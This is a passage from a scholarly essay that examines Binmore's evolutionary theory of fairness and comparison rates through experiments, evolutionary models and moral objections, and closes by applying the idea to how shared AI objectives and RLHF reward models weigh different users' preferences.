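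Status has the same effect on the numbers. Binmore predicts that high status reduces a person's fair share. In the example, this holds for gains over the state of nature, since Adam, who has the higher status, gains 0.56 utils and Eve gains 0.65. Yet Adam gets 58 percent of the money. This may explain why the poor relation at the eighteenth-century dinner table had to limit how much he ate of his favorite dish, even though the theory assigns him a high index. It also means that an experimenter who counted only the money might wrongly conclude that the prediction had failed.

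The prediction about need rests on a debatable assumption. Le Pargneux explains that Binmore assumes need makes people more willing to take risks, and therefore tougher bargainers. That could be true of someone who will starve without a large share, but need might also make someone desperate to avoid leaving with nothing. If Adam's utility were the fourth root of *y*, which makes him more cautious than Eve, he would get only a third of the money and his index would fall to 0.93 of hers. So the theory predicts that needy people get more only if they are willing to take risks.

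The cross-cultural evidence on proportional sharing fits the rows for effort and, more loosely, ability. It doesn't show that all four factors have the same effect everywhere, and it provides little information about status, where Binmore's prediction is the most distinctive. A proper test would have to vary each factor separately in several societies. It would also have to measure utilities, because the index and the share of the money can move in opposite directions.

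### Arbitrators with nothing at stake

Experimenters can't make people forget who they are, but they can test whether people with a stake in a dispute would settle it the same way as someone without one. Halko and Miettinen (2017), in *From ideals to deals*, did this with students in Finland. A rich player started with 6 euros and a poor player with nothing, and they had to divide another 12 euros. Each demanded a share without knowing the other's demand. Each also stated how they would divide the money if they alone could decide, and so did two arbitrators, whose payment didn't depend on the division. A simulated dice roll then determined which of these decisions counted.

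The 98 people who began as arbitrators gave the poor player 6.94 euros on average. Their two most common choices were 6 euros, which splits the new money equally, and 9 euros, which leaves both players with the same total. Both choices treat a euro as worth the same to either player, but only the 9-euro choice counts the rich player's first 6 euros. In Binmore's terms, the two groups of arbitrators disagreed about the starting point for measuring gains rather than about the comparison rate.

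The players with a stake were less impartial. When they alone could decide, rich players gave the poor player 5.13 euros, while poor players took 7.43. Players and arbitrators then switched roles. The gap between what the rich gave and what the poor took was wider among players who had been arbitrators, at 5.24 and 8.26 euros, although Halko and Miettinen had expected these players to be more impartial. The change was significant for the two groups together but not for either alone. Having been a player didn't bias people when they became arbitrators.

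This is some evidence against the idea that people automatically adopt an impartial standpoint when they divide things. But Binmore thinks fairness evolved to help people coordinate, and someone who decides alone doesn't need to coordinate. The demands are closer to the problem he has in mind, because if they came to more than 12 euros, both players lost everything, including the rich player's first 6 euros. On average, rich players without experience as arbitrators demanded 5.40 euros and poor players demanded 6.07, for a total slightly below the 12 euros available.

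These moderate demands don't fit the Nash solution, though. Since disagreement left both players with nothing, the Nash solution maximizes the product of their final amounts. If utility is proportional to money, it gives each player 9 euros in total, so the rich player gets only 3 of the 12 euros. The egalitarian solution with equal weights gives the same result. Most players seem to have started from an equal split of the new money, even though the rules gave the poor player a strong bargaining position. This simple convention predicts their behavior better than either solution does, in a game they had never played before.

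An arbitrator's position also differs from the original position, because a person behind the veil may turn out to be either party and so has a selfish reason to care about both, while an arbitrator has no personal stake. Halko and Miettinen cite an earlier experiment that came closer to the original position, in which people chose how to divide money before they knew whether they would be rich or poor. Some didn't compensate the poor at all, some compensated them fully and others compensated them partly. The same differences appeared, more weakly, when people knew which position they had. So a veil doesn't produce agreement by itself, even among people in the same experiment.

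### Imagined agreements

Moral psychologists have recently studied whether people judge actions by what the parties would agree to. According to one theory, virtual bargaining, people often settle on what they would have agreed to if they could have negotiated.

Le Pargneux describes experiments by Sydney Levine and colleagues in which a stranger offers someone a large sum, such as a million dollars, to paint a neighbor's house blue without asking the neighbor. Many participants thought it acceptable to break the usual rule against altering other people's property if the sum was large enough to compensate the neighbor. They were more willing to break the rule if the neighbor was a reasonable person who would probably have agreed. They also thought it better to compensate the neighbor than to give the money to charity or to another person whose property someone had altered. A concern for total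 welfare would not explain this preference.

In a follow-up study that varied the stakes, about a third of participants relied on imagined bargains throughout, a third always followed the rule, and a third switched between the two depending on how much was at stake. Some people seem to just follow a rule, as drivers at a crossroads do in Sugden's objection, while others seem to do something closer to what Binmore describes, and the same person may do both.

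But none of these experiments uses a veil of ignorance. The participants imagine what the painter and the neighbor would agree to when both know who owns the house. Le Pargneux adds that it isn't clear whether people ever imagine the bargaining itself or just recognize an arrangement that would benefit both sides.

Le Pargneux and the psychologist Fiery Cushman have also studied how moral judgments respond to bargaining power. They wrote 12 scenarios in which two people both benefit if either of them does something unpleasant, such as traveling to a client's office. One person had more bargaining power because he or she had either less at stake or a better alternative. In five experiments, participants' judgments about who could ask the other to do the job, or refuse to do it, consistently favored the more powerful person.

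This is striking support for Binmore's view that fairness balances power rather than replacing it. But it doesn't show that comparison rates have drifted toward the Nash solution, because someone who used the egalitarian solution with a fixed rate would often make the same judgments. Equalizing Adam and Eve's gains requires Adam to take on more of the burden if he has more to gain from an agreement than Eve, or if she would do better than him without one.

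Varying the two people's patience would provide a sharper test. In Rubinstein's model, a more patient bargainer gets more, but patience alone doesn't affect the feasible set or the state of nature, so it makes no difference to an egalitarian with a fixed comparison rate. If people favored the more patient party in their moral judgments even in unfamiliar situations, they would seem to be imagining the bargain directly, without an original position or a comparison rate.

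### Groups that learned different conventions

The best evidence that ideas of fairness follow bargaining comes from an experiment in *Focal Points and Bargaining* (Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues, 1993). The experiment divided 252 University of Michigan students into groups of 12. In each round, a computer paired the students within each group to play the demand game, in which incompatible demands leave both players with nothing. They played for lottery tickets, and every ten rounds each ticket gave its holder a 1 percent chance of winning $10.

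Player 1 could get up to 10 tickets and player 2 only 5, but everyone spent about half the rounds in each role, so it was natural to count the players' tickets equally. With equal weights, the egalitarian solution gives each player 4.1 tickets, the Nash solution gives 8.4 to player 1 and 2.9 to player 2, and the utilitarian solution gives them 9.9 and 2.1. The experimenters included a fourth candidate, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both players the same fraction of the most they could get, or 6.8 and 3.4 tickets here. They also made pairs of demands near the edge of the feasible set compatible only some of the time. As we saw earlier, this sort of uncertainty favors the Nash solution.

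Before the real rounds began, each student played ten practice rounds against robots that the experimenters had programmed to move gradually toward one of the four solutions. The students then played one another for 40 rounds. The practice worked, in that most groups began close to the solution the robots had taught them. What they did next depended on which solution it was:

| Solution taught | Player 1's tickets at that solution | Player 1's median demand at the end | Median "fair" demand for player 1 |
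| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egalitarian (5 groups) | 4.1 | 6.35 to 7.20 | 5.55 to 7.10 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky (3 groups) | 6.8 | 7.20 to 8.15 | 6.90 to 7.85 |
| Nash (3 groups) | 8.4 | 8.00 to 8.55 | 7.95 to 8.20 |

Another five groups learned the utilitarian solution but began to leave it almost at once. Binmore and colleagues had expected this solution to be especially attractive because it gave everyone the most tickets over the session. Someone who played one round in each role would get 12 tickets at the utilitarian solution, 11.3 at the Nash solution and 8.2 at the egalitarian one. But player 2 in any round could gain by asking for slightly more than 2.1, and people did ask for more. This fits Binmore's view that a utilitarian agreement needs someone to enforce it, even when everyone would benefit from keeping it.

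The egalitarian groups, however, are a problem for his account of the short run. Nobody enforced agreements in this experiment, and it was natural to weight the two players equally, so people who used his version of the original position should have stayed at 4.1 tickets each. Instead, the groups moved steadily away from that split. At the start of the real rounds, a typical player could have gained about half a ticket by changing a demand, but by the end only about 0.03 tickets, worth a third of a cent.

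Most egalitarian groups didn't reach the Nash solution either. The computer accepted demands only in steps of a tenth of a ticket, so the game had 12 equilibria in which both players could expect to get something. These ranged from 6.3 to 9.3 tickets for player 1. Groups that had learned the egalitarian solution ended near the low end of this range, and those that had learned the Nash solution ended near the middle. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, a later review, cites the experiment as an example of how an equilibrium induced by experimenters can have lasting effects.

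After the last round, the students were free to say what division they thought was fair. Their answers closely matched what their own group had been doing. Across the 21 groups, each extra ticket in player 1's final median demand went with almost exactly one extra ticket in the median demand that the group called fair. Final demands accounted for 73 percent of the variation between groups in what they called fair, but only 14 percent of the variation between individuals. Only 35 percent of the students said that people ought to "play fair" in a situation like this. The rest thought it acceptable to use whatever bargaining power one had.

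We can convert the groups' answers to comparison rates by treating each fair division as an egalitarian solution and dividing player 2's tickets by player 1's. The groups that had learned the egalitarian solution started at a rate of 1 and ended between 0.48 and 0.66. Those that had learned the Nash solution ended between 0.36 and 0.38, close to 0.35, the rate at which the Nash and egalitarian solutions coincide. On this reading, the egalitarian groups' rates moved in the direction Binmore predicts, but only part of the way.

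The students may not have had comparison rates at all, though. They may have called behavior fair because it was familiar, which is how Sugden explains why drivers resent people who ignore the order of arrival. An experimenter could have tested this by adding a new game with a different feasible set after the last round. Students who had acquired a new rate would have applied it to the new game, while students who had only got used to certain demands would have had little idea of what was fair there.

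The screen display may also have encouraged the students to chase small gains, because it showed them which demand would have done best against the others' most recent demands. Binmore and colleagues acknowledge this, and they ran five more groups without that information. These groups started from the egalitarian solution and moved even further away from it. So the information probably doesn't explain the main result, though all the groups could still see what everyone else had recently demanded.

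### Models of how fair shares evolve

Computer models can show whether a pattern of sharing would evolve under given conditions. For Binmore's theory, it also matters whether a standard for comparing people's utility evolves in the model or is built into it.

Philosophers including Justin Bruner have examined whether evolution favors the Nash solution. To see why it might, we can suppose that large populations of Adams and Eves play the Meeting Game with only places 3 and 7 available. Place 3 gives Adam a gain of 12 and Eve 32, while place 7 gives them 30 and 20. Each Adam demands either 12 or 30, each Eve demands either 20 or 32, and both get nothing if their demands are incompatible. Adams do better by demanding 30 if more than 12/30, or 40 percent, of Eves demand 20. Eves do better by demanding 32 if more than 20/32, or 62.5 percent, of Adams demand 12.

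If the starting mixture is random and people switch to whichever demand is doing better, there is a 37.5 percent chance that both populations will move straight to place 7 and a 15 percent chance that they will move straight to place 3. In the remaining cases, the outcome depends on how quickly each population adjusts. Place 7 has the advantage because 12/30 is smaller than 20/32. This is equivalent to 12 × 32 being smaller than 30 × 20, so the convention with the larger product of gains is easier to reach.

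This calculation doesn't use a comparison rate, because Adams compare their payoffs only with those of other Adams, and Eves with those of other Eves. But the advantage shrinks when the alternatives are similar. Between places 6 and 7, the chances are 13.3 percent and 16.7 percent. Evolution of this kind makes the Nash solution somewhat more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Some groups in the Michigan experiment also settled a good distance from it.

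Jason McKenzie Alexander and Brian Skyrms modeled people on a grid who bargain over a cake with their neighbors and copy whichever neighbor is doing best. Equal division nearly always takes over, because people who demand half do well with each other, while people who demand more get nothing from each other. The players are interchangeable and success means getting more cake, so the model assumes a one-for-one comparison of utility. It helps explain why equals split things equally, but not how people who differ settle on a rate for comparing their utility.

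In *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, Debove, Baumard and André try to explain unequal shares by simulating 500 individuals, some of whom produced twice as much as others. When two individuals met, one offered a division of what they would produce together, and the other accepted it or kept looking for a partner. At first, everyone made stingy offers and was willing to accept anything. Those who collected more resources over their lives had more offspring, who inherited their parents' habits of offering and accepting.

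When it was easy to find new partners, less productive individuals evolved to offer more productive ones 66 percent of the joint product, the same share that the more productive ones contributed. If a productive individual makes 2 units and a less productive one makes 1, two productive individuals who work together can get 2 units each, so neither has any reason to accept less than 2 of the 3 units available with a less productive partner. When finding a new partner took a long time, productive individuals could not credibly threaten to leave, and whoever made the offer kept nearly everything.

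This model produces the proportions without utils or empathetic preferences. Resources turn into offspring at the same rate for everyone, so fitness is a common unit from the start. The result conflicts less with Binmore's theory of bargaining than it may seem to. Two bargainers with nothing to fall back on would split the 3 units equally, but as in the Meeting Game, an outside offer matters when it is better than the bargain. The productive individual can get 2 units elsewhere, which is more than the 1.5 from an equal split, and so gets 2. But if this explains proportional sharing, people don't need an original position to arrive at it.

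Le Pargneux describes a related theory by André and colleagues that goes further. They argue that people evolved to seek a good reputation as partners, and that people's moral sense therefore leads them to work out a version of the Nash solution in each interaction. The Nash solution needs no comparison rate, so this theory uses neither the veil of ignorance nor comparison rates, but still accounts for much of what Binmore wants to explain.

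The model most directly relevant to Binmore's mechanism comes from *Evolution of fairness in the divide-a-lottery game* (Kim and Lee, 2023), which studies how preferences evolve. Two players bid in turn for shares of a prize whose size they don't yet know, and they get nothing if their bids add up to more than the prize. Rational players care only about their own expected winnings. Fair players also dislike any difference between the two bids. As in Binmore's account, people bargain with the preferences they have, and preferences that lead to larger winnings become more common.

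If the prize can be anything from 0 to 1, two rational players bid 1/2 and 1/4. They ask for too much and often end up with nothing, so they average 0.094 each. Two fair players, meaning those with the strongest preference for fairness in the model, average 0.115 each. When a fair player meets a rational one, the fair player averages 0.119 and the rational one 0.107. Fair players do better than rational ones whichever type they meet, so they take over the population.

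This happens because a fair player's opponent knows what she is like and bids less aggressively. When Kim and Lee assumed that players know only how common each type is, rational players took over under most conditions. When they assumed that players know only their close neighbors' preferences, both types survived. Binmore's empathy equilibrium also requires players to know each other's preferences, and these results show that relaxing this condition can reverse what evolves. But the model can't show how comparison rates evolve, because its fair players always compare bids one for one.

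### A missing test

Proportional sharing is the only one of Binmore's four claims that has been tested directly, and those tests used money or other rewards rather than utils. Nobody seems to have tested the empathy equilibrium. The Michigan experiment came closest, but it measured what students demanded and what they called fair in a single game. It didn't measure their empathetic preferences, and they didn't bargain behind a veil of ignorance.

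A laboratory test seems feasible. In the example with √*y* utils, suppose a group has long shared money equally, and Adam's part of the work then starts to cost him 0.2 utils. While people still use their old rate, the egalitarian solution gives him 64 percent of the money, which leaves both with a net gain of 0.6 utils. As the rate adjusts, his share should fall to 58 percent, though his work is no easier. If people only compensate each other for effort, his share should stay at 64 percent. Experimenters could also hide players' past choices from their partners in some groups to see whether the rate still adjusts.

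## Whether evolved comparison rates have moral authority

Suppose experiments showed that comparison rates evolve just as Binmore thinks they do. We would then know how people in a given society weigh Adam's interests against Eve's, but not whether they ought to weigh them that way. There are three things we might use an evolved rate for:

- describing how people judge what is fair
- predicting which reforms they will accept as fair
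- deciding how much each person's interests ought to count.

Binmore uses comparison rates to describe and predict. He predicts that nobody will consent to a reform on grounds of fairness if its burdens and benefits seem unfairly shared under their society's customs. He says that neither he nor anyone else has a source of moral authority on how much people ought to count. He regards his own hopes for a better society as accidents of his life and culture, but he still holds them, and he thinks people with similar hopes can change society if enough of them are close to positions of power.

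Binmore's view is a limited form of relativism. He thinks everyone shares the structure of the original position, but he recognizes no standpoint from which one society's comparison rates are correct and another's are mistaken. Sugden, who rejects much of the theory, agrees with him that philosophers have no special access to moral truth.

Binmore nevertheless wants reformers to use the original position for larger questions than who washes the dishes. In his chapter for Fleurbaey and colleagues, he compares it to a useful tool washed up on a beach, and invites people who share his cultural prejudices to join him in using it. But they must use the comparison rates people actually have, not the rates a philosopher would prefer.

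Binmore can recommend the original position as a tool without contradicting his denial that anyone has moral authority. As Ślepowroński explains, his advice is only that the tool is the best way to get a certain result if you want that result. But once comparison rates have settled, fair shares match what people would get by bargaining. So if an institution has lasted long enough, people will consider even its harsh terms fair by their own rates. The original position could then help them share new opportunities, but it would give them no reason to change the old terms.

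### The objection from power

Many critics think this makes evolved rates unfit for moral use. We can set out their objection in five steps:

1. Comparison rates settle where fair shares match what people would get by bargaining.
2. What people get by bargaining depends on their power, including what they can take by force.
3. Some of this power is unjust, such as a master's power over a slave.
4. A rate that results from unjust power builds the injustice into people's judgments of fairness.
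5. So anyone who uses the rate to decide what is fair repeats the injustice.

The first two steps are part of Binmore's own theory. He could reply to the third that calling the master's power unjust only expresses the speaker's aspirations. But the objection still works for anyone who shares those aspirations, as nearly all his readers do. Most people accept that a contract between a large company and a small one can be fair despite their unequal bargaining power, but it is much harder to accept that the standard for judging contracts should itself come from a contest of power.

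The fourth step is less secure, because a standard with an ugly history might still be a good one. In another chapter of the volume that Fleurbaey and colleagues edited, the political philosopher Brian Barry similarly argues that whether a desire is good depends on its content, not its origin. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what happens when people use a rate that evolved under slavery.

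### A master and a slave

Suppose that Adam is Eve's master and that together they can produce 100 units of goods if she works willingly. If they don't agree on terms, he can still force 49 units out of her and leave her with nothing. As in earlier examples, *x* units are worth √*x* utils to either of them. They are alike in every way that affects their well-being, so an outsider who cared only about well-being would count their utils one for one.

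In the state of nature, Adam, the master, gets 7 utils and Eve, the slave, gets none. The Nash solution gives him 82 units and her 18. He gains about 2.03 utils over the state of nature and she gains 4.29, so the comparison rate settles at about 2.1, which means one of his utils counts for as much as 2.1 of hers.

Now we can change the comparison rate, the master's power or both:

| Can Adam still use force? | Comparison rate | Rule | Adam's units | Eve's units |
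| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 2.1 | either | 82 | 18 |
| Yes | 1 | utilitarian | 50 | 50 |
| Yes | 1 | egalitarian | 93 | 7 |
| No | 2.1 | utilitarian | 82 | 18 |
| No | 2.1 | egalitarian | 18 | 82 |
| No | 1 | either | 50 | 50 |

The objection is right about the utilitarian rule. If someone frees Eve but a government keeps maximizing the weighted sum at the old rate, she still gets only 18 units, because that rate resulted from Adam's former power and still favors him.

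Under the egalitarian rule, which Binmore thinks people actually use, the injustice comes from the starting point instead. The rule equalizes weighted gains over the state of nature, so Adam keeps the 7 utils he can take by force before anything is shared. The high weight on his utils then reduces his share of the gains, which partly offsets his advantage. If a reformer persuades everyone to weight the two equally but leaves Adam his power, Eve's share falls from 18 units to 7. For this rule, the objection's fourth step should therefore be that measuring gains from a starting point one person imposed by force builds that force into the result.

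The egalitarian rule also implies that people would at first consider it fair for a newly freed Eve to get 82 units. This is hard to believe, and people would more likely keep seeing the old shares as fair, much as the Michigan students called fair whatever their group had been doing. If so, Sugden's explanation of fairness, in which people resent departures from a familiar rule, fits the case better than Binmore's, and the injustice would continue after the master lost his power under either rule.

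### When people adapt to their position

So far, slavery has affected only what Adam and Eve can get by bargaining, but it may also affect what they want and how they compare themselves with others. Qizilbash (2007), in *The Adaptation Problem, Evolution and Normative Economics*, starts from Amartya Sen's observation that underdogs learn to live with their situation, partly to survive. Qizilbash argues that this is a problem for Binmore, since social evolution forms the empathetic preferences that people use to compare themselves with others.

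Suppose a wife has grown up in a society where everyone, including her, thinks a husband's leisure matters more than his wife's. Binmore's thin veil leaves these empathetic preferences in place, so the couple may agree behind it that she should do all the washing up. Rawls designed the original position to keep people's status from influencing the principles they choose, but as Ślepowroński notes, following Qizilbash, status influences Binmore's version through the comparison rate. The couple's agreement is therefore poor evidence that the arrangement is good for her.

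Barry would reply that there is nothing wrong with adapting as such. People in Mexico grow up liking enchiladas and people in England fish fingers, and nobody thinks their pleasure counts for less. When an adapted desire does seem irrational, he thinks the problem is something other than the adaptation, often a false belief.

This suggests a way to criticize some comparison rates without claiming any moral authority. Binmore mentions that Aristotle thought barbarians were natural slaves and that Spinoza wrote about the natural inferiority of women. These are factual claims, and both are false. If a society's comparison rate depends on such beliefs, evidence may be enough to change it. But evidence alone won't change the mind of a master who already knows that his slave suffers as he would, and who gives her welfare less weight because he has the power to.

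### Starting from judgments people already hold

Binmore gives a practical reply to the objection, asking what anyone would have gained by calling for the abolition of slavery in classical times, when even Aristotle defended it. He thinks reformers should first study the society they have and work out which other arrangements they could reach with the power available to them, and only then ask which of these would be best. He says philosophers who instead describe what would be fair in an ideal world make things harder for reformers who have some hope of changing people's minds.

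He thinks radicals on the left forget that fairness can only select among equilibria, so they propose arrangements that can't last. Conservatives, in his view, understand that a society must be stable but overlook that other stable arrangements may exist.

Much of this is good advice, but it concerns prediction. Even if abolition was impossible in ancient Athens, that wouldn't mean Athenians weighed slaves' utility correctly, and Binmore doesn't say they did. His reply explains why a reformer needs to know the evolved rate, but it gives no reason to accept that rate as a measure of what slaves are owed.

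The reply also seems to underestimate the power of argument. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716) argued against slavery at a time when European powers ran large slave colonies. In Jorati's reconstruction, he argued that slavery violates natural rights, and that principles of equity and piety forbid it or at least strictly limit what masters may do. He then argued that slavery could be justified at most for someone permanently incapable of conducting herself well, and it is very doubtful that anyone fits this description.

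This last argument is close to what Binmore recommends. It starts from something like Aristotle's own defense of slavery and shows that the defense applies to hardly anyone. But that defense isn't a comparison rate. People also hold beliefs about rights, religion and human abilities, and a reformer can use these to challenge how they weigh one another.

Slavery survived for more than a century after Leibniz died, so Binmore could say that Leibniz's arguments against it achieved little at the time. But later reformers could use arguments like these when conditions were better. Binmore himself says that people can change society when enough of them share an aspiration, and arguments are one way people come to share one. What is feasible therefore depends partly on what reformers have already said, including arguments that seemed hopeless at the time.

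### Comparisons that track well-being

The main alternative is that comparisons should track how well people's lives go, whatever their culture believes. On this view, an evolved rate is at best an estimate of the correct one. A society that counts a master's utils for twice as much as a slave's is mistaken, just as it could be mistaken about the distance to the moon. We have already seen Broome's and Adler's reasons for thinking that well-being depends on more than what people prefer.

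To replace evolved rates, a theory of this kind needs an account of what makes a life go well, weights for the different parts of a good life, and a way to measure how much better one life is than another. It also needs evidence that we can gather without simply asking people what their culture taught them.

Binmore thinks his opponents have not supplied the weights needed to compare one person's gain with another's loss. In his chapter for Fleurbaey and colleagues, he discusses philosophers who replace utility with lists of supposedly objective goods, of which Rawls's primary goods are the best known. Suppose a policy would give Adam an extra year of good health and cost Eve $5,000. We can't use a list that includes health and income to judge the policy until we decide how much money a year of health is worth. If we say $10,000, Adam's gain is larger, and if we say $3,000, Eve's loss is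 larger. Binmore complains that these philosophers just assert that their criteria apply to everyone. He uses Bentham's word "ipsedixist" for people who present their own prejudices as moral commands.

Similarly, we can't count everyone equally until someone has chosen the units of people's utility scales. Ślepowroński cites the philosopher Christoph Schmidt-Petri, who points out that a classical utilitarian would give everyone the same social index. But equal indices mean nothing without those units. In our example, we could call a rate of 1 impartial only because we had assumed that Adam and Eve were alike.

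The demand for exact weights is too strong in extreme cases, though. Hunger, pain and exhaustion affect most people in broadly similar ways. If every reasonable account of well-being put the rate between Adam and Eve between 0.7 and 1.4, we could reject 2.1 without knowing which account was right. A theory of well-being can therefore be most useful in extreme cases, where evolved rates are least trustworthy. We would need more precision to decide who should get the last helping of a popular dish, and there an evolved rate may be the best guide available.

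Binmore's emphasis on enforcement is a fair challenge to anyone who wants to put a theory of well-being into practice, because even a complete theory would not make powerful people follow it. However, the challenge is about whether people will comply, and a standard can be correct even if the people who violate it ignore it.

### Could the theory undermine egalitarian policy?

Binmore hopes that understanding fairness will help people build a fairer society. Ślepowroński, writing in the journal *Œconomia* in 2025, argues that Binmore's theory may do the opposite. He assumes for the sake of argument that Binmore is right about how fairness evolved and asks what would follow for public policy.

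One difficulty is scale. Binmore repeatedly warns against drawing conclusions about whole societies from small, close-knit groups. He says people who cooperate in one-shot laboratory games are applying fairness outside the domain for which it evolved. Ślepowroński replies that using the original position for national policy does the same. Nearly all the foragers Binmore discusses eat what they find within a few days. Farmers and industrial workers store what they produce and wait much longer for the benefits, so arrangements that share everything at once might leave them poorer. Ślepowroński concludes that we may feel drawn to equal sharing because it suited our ancestors, whether or not it suits us.

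He also complains that Binmore never explains what using fairness more widely would mean in practice. It could mean higher taxes on the rich, a different health service or compulsory sharing like that of foragers, and Binmore doesn't apply his model to any of these.

Ślepowroński's other main criticism is that Binmore doesn't compare fairness with other ways of coordinating. Prices coordinate millions of strangers who know nothing about one another's preferences. People also follow leaders, obey laws, keep to old conventions and copy prestigious people. In disasters, when failing to coordinate can be fatal, societies generally turn to a chain of command. To recommend fairness for large problems, Binmore would have to show that it works better than these alternatives.

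The argument about scale shows only that fairness may fail in large societies. Binmore's theory suggests a more specific problem. By his account, the original position leads to egalitarian results without outside enforcement and utilitarian results with it. If reformers move it from household decisions to legislation, which the state can enforce, they may therefore change the result as well as the scale. In the example of the freed slave, this is the difference between 82 units and 18.

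Ślepowroński's request for a comparison with other methods is reasonable, though some of the examples concern a different problem. A market can coordinate production very well, but what each person gets depends on who owned what at the start. An emergency commander can decide quickly who goes where, but someone still has to decide who pays afterwards. People may want fairness to settle questions of this kind even where prices and commands coordinate most activity. But Binmore thinks fairness evolved in groups without leaders, so he still has to explain how much modern societies, which have leaders, need it.

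A more basic worry is that people who learn that past power relations produced their beliefs about fairness may see no reason to go on thinking those beliefs are justified. Hédoin (2018), in *Naturalism and Moral Conventionalism*, argues that this makes Binmore's account vulnerable to moral skepticism. He considers the answer that fairness is a convention, but concludes that Binmore's version of this answer leaves nothing special about fairness norms. He prefers accounts that emphasize people's reasons for establishing a convention.

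How much the discovery matters seems to depend on whether people's interests conflict. A driver who learns that keeping left is only a convention has as much reason as before to keep left. A slave who learns that the comparison rate reflects her master's power has a new reason to want a different one, and her master has a reason to keep the discovery quiet. Ślepowroński thinks the theory encourages skepticism about fairness but not about morality as a whole. But this skepticism could also help egalitarians, because people who consider a large inequality fair may be relying on a rate they no longer trust.

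### A local role for fairness

Ślepowroński's remedy is to use fairness as one method among several in a "polycentric" order, a society with many partly independent decision-making centers. Villages, professional associations and other small bodies would use fairness to decide who is eligible for shared resources, how benefits should match contributions, and how severely to punish rule-breakers. Higher authorities would provide large public services, settle disputes, and protect basic liberties, due process and the right to leave. He draws on Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and pastures.

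He suggests comparing methods by how well they work at large scales, how much they cost to enforce, how well they handle differences between people, and who gains from them. He also sees two dangers. A small community might use its own idea of fairness to keep some members in a lower caste, so every community would need to respect certain basic rights. One community's choices might also harm its neighbors, for example if its zoning rules shut out poorer people, so higher authorities might have to arrange payments or share tax revenue between communities.

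The proposal fits the evidence for Binmore's theory better than his own ambitions do. People in a small group are more likely to share a comparison rate and to know one another's preferences, and the model requires both. The proposal also lets a society try fairness in one area without depending on it everywhere.

It does less to answer the objection from power. The household and the plantation are both small groups, and much of the historical injustice toward women and slaves took place within them. Ślepowroński recognizes this danger and relies on basic rights to prevent it. But someone has to decide which rights everyone should have and whose interests may give way to protect them. These decisions also require comparisons between people, and using evolved local rates to make them would bring back the problem that the rights were meant to solve. Deciding which matters to leave to markets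 and which to local fairness raises the same difficulty, because some people will do better under one method than the other.

The right to leave is the most promising part of the remedy, because it changes people's bargaining positions directly. As in the Meeting Game, though, an outside offer has to beat the existing bargain. Eve gets 18 units from her master, so a legal right to go somewhere that offers her 10 would change nothing. If the offer were 30, he would have to give her at least that much to keep her. If Binmore is right about how rates evolve, her better terms would eventually also change what people consider fair. A reformer who wants people to weigh Eve differently might therefore do more by improving her alternatives than by telling them how much she should count.

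## Evolved comparison rates in the objective of a shared AI

An AI system that serves several people has to weigh their interests against one another. If its designers program it to maximize a weighted sum of the users' utilities, they have to supply comparison rates, even if they do so without realizing it. A common default is to put everyone's scores on a standard scale and add them with equal weights, but different standard scales imply different rates.

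Suppose Adam and Eve share a household robot with one spare hour a day. It can water the orchard, draw water from the well or mend the roof. One way to standardize their utilities is to score each person's worst job 0 and best job 1. Another is to then divide each person's scores by their sum, so that each person's scores add up to 1.

| Job | Adam, 0 to 1 | Eve, 0 to 1 | Sum | Adam, adding to 1 | Eve, adding to 1 | Sum |
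| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orchard | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0 | **0.83** |
| Well | 0.2 | 1 | **1.20** | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Roof | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The robot goes to the well under the first method and to the orchard under the second. On the 0-to-1 scales, choosing the orchard over the well gives Adam 0.8 more and Eve 1 less, so the robot chooses the orchard if *U*/*V* is above 1.25. This ratio is 1 under the first method and 1.5 under the second. It is higher under the second only because Eve likes two of the jobs and so has a larger total to divide by.

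The second method also depends on which jobs are on the list. Suppose the robot could also trim the hedge, which Adam values at 0.9 and Eve at 0. Adam's total rises to 2.1, *U*/*V* falls to 0.86, and the robot switches from the orchard to the well. Adam loses the orchard because the hedge was added to the list, even though neither he nor Eve prefers the hedge to the orchard.

Caradonna and Raines show that several well-known methods differ only in the common unit they assume. Adding scores on 0-to-1 scales assumes that moving a person from their worst outcome to their best is worth the same for everyone. The Nash solution maximizes the product of people's gains, which is equivalent to maximizing the sum of the logarithms of those gains, so it treats the same percentage increase in anyone's gain as equally valuable.

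Measuring everything in money doesn't avoid the choice. In an example with three households, Caradonna and Raines compare taxes on two different goods that raise the same revenue. On a scale with a common unit, the households' losses total 0.65 for the first tax and 0.88 for the second. If we instead convert each household's utility into dollars at fixed reference prices, the losses are 1.55 and 1.31, so the second tax looks better.

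### How AI training adds people up

Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model, which gives each response a score. They then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that someone with utility function *u* prefers response *x* to response *y* with probability

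1/(1 + e<sup>−*β*(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))</sup>),

where *β* measures how sharply choices respond to differences in utility.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that such comparisons identify only relative rewards, so developers either normalize the rewards or use only the comparisons and rankings that the rewards imply. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that the model links the strength of people's preference for an option to how consistently they choose it.

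Using the same *β* for everyone amounts to setting a comparison rate. Suppose Adam and Eve care equally about getting their favorite response, but Adam clicks carelessly, so he picks his favorite 73 percent of the time while Eve picks hers 95 percent. The model then treats her preference as about three times as strong as his.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, make these assumptions explicit. They put every user's utility between 0 and 1, give everyone the same *β*, and aim to maximize average utility. They calculate a method's distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves in the worst case.

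Some distortion is unavoidable because comparisons leave out too much information. Suppose *β* is 5, a tenth of users prefer response *x* to *y* by a full util, and everyone else prefers *y* by 0.08. Then *x* wins 46 percent of comparisons, although it has the higher average utility. It would also win 46 percent if every user preferred *y* by about 0.03, in which case *y* would have the higher average. With one comparison from each user, a developer can't tell these populations apart.

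For large *β*, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method using one comparison per user can guarantee a distortion below about *β*/2. Standard training has a distortion of at least about *β*, and this can grow exponentially with *β* when the chatbot has to stay close to its original behavior. A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the *β*/2 bound. (Its name refers to Nash equilibrium, not to the Nash bargaining solution.)

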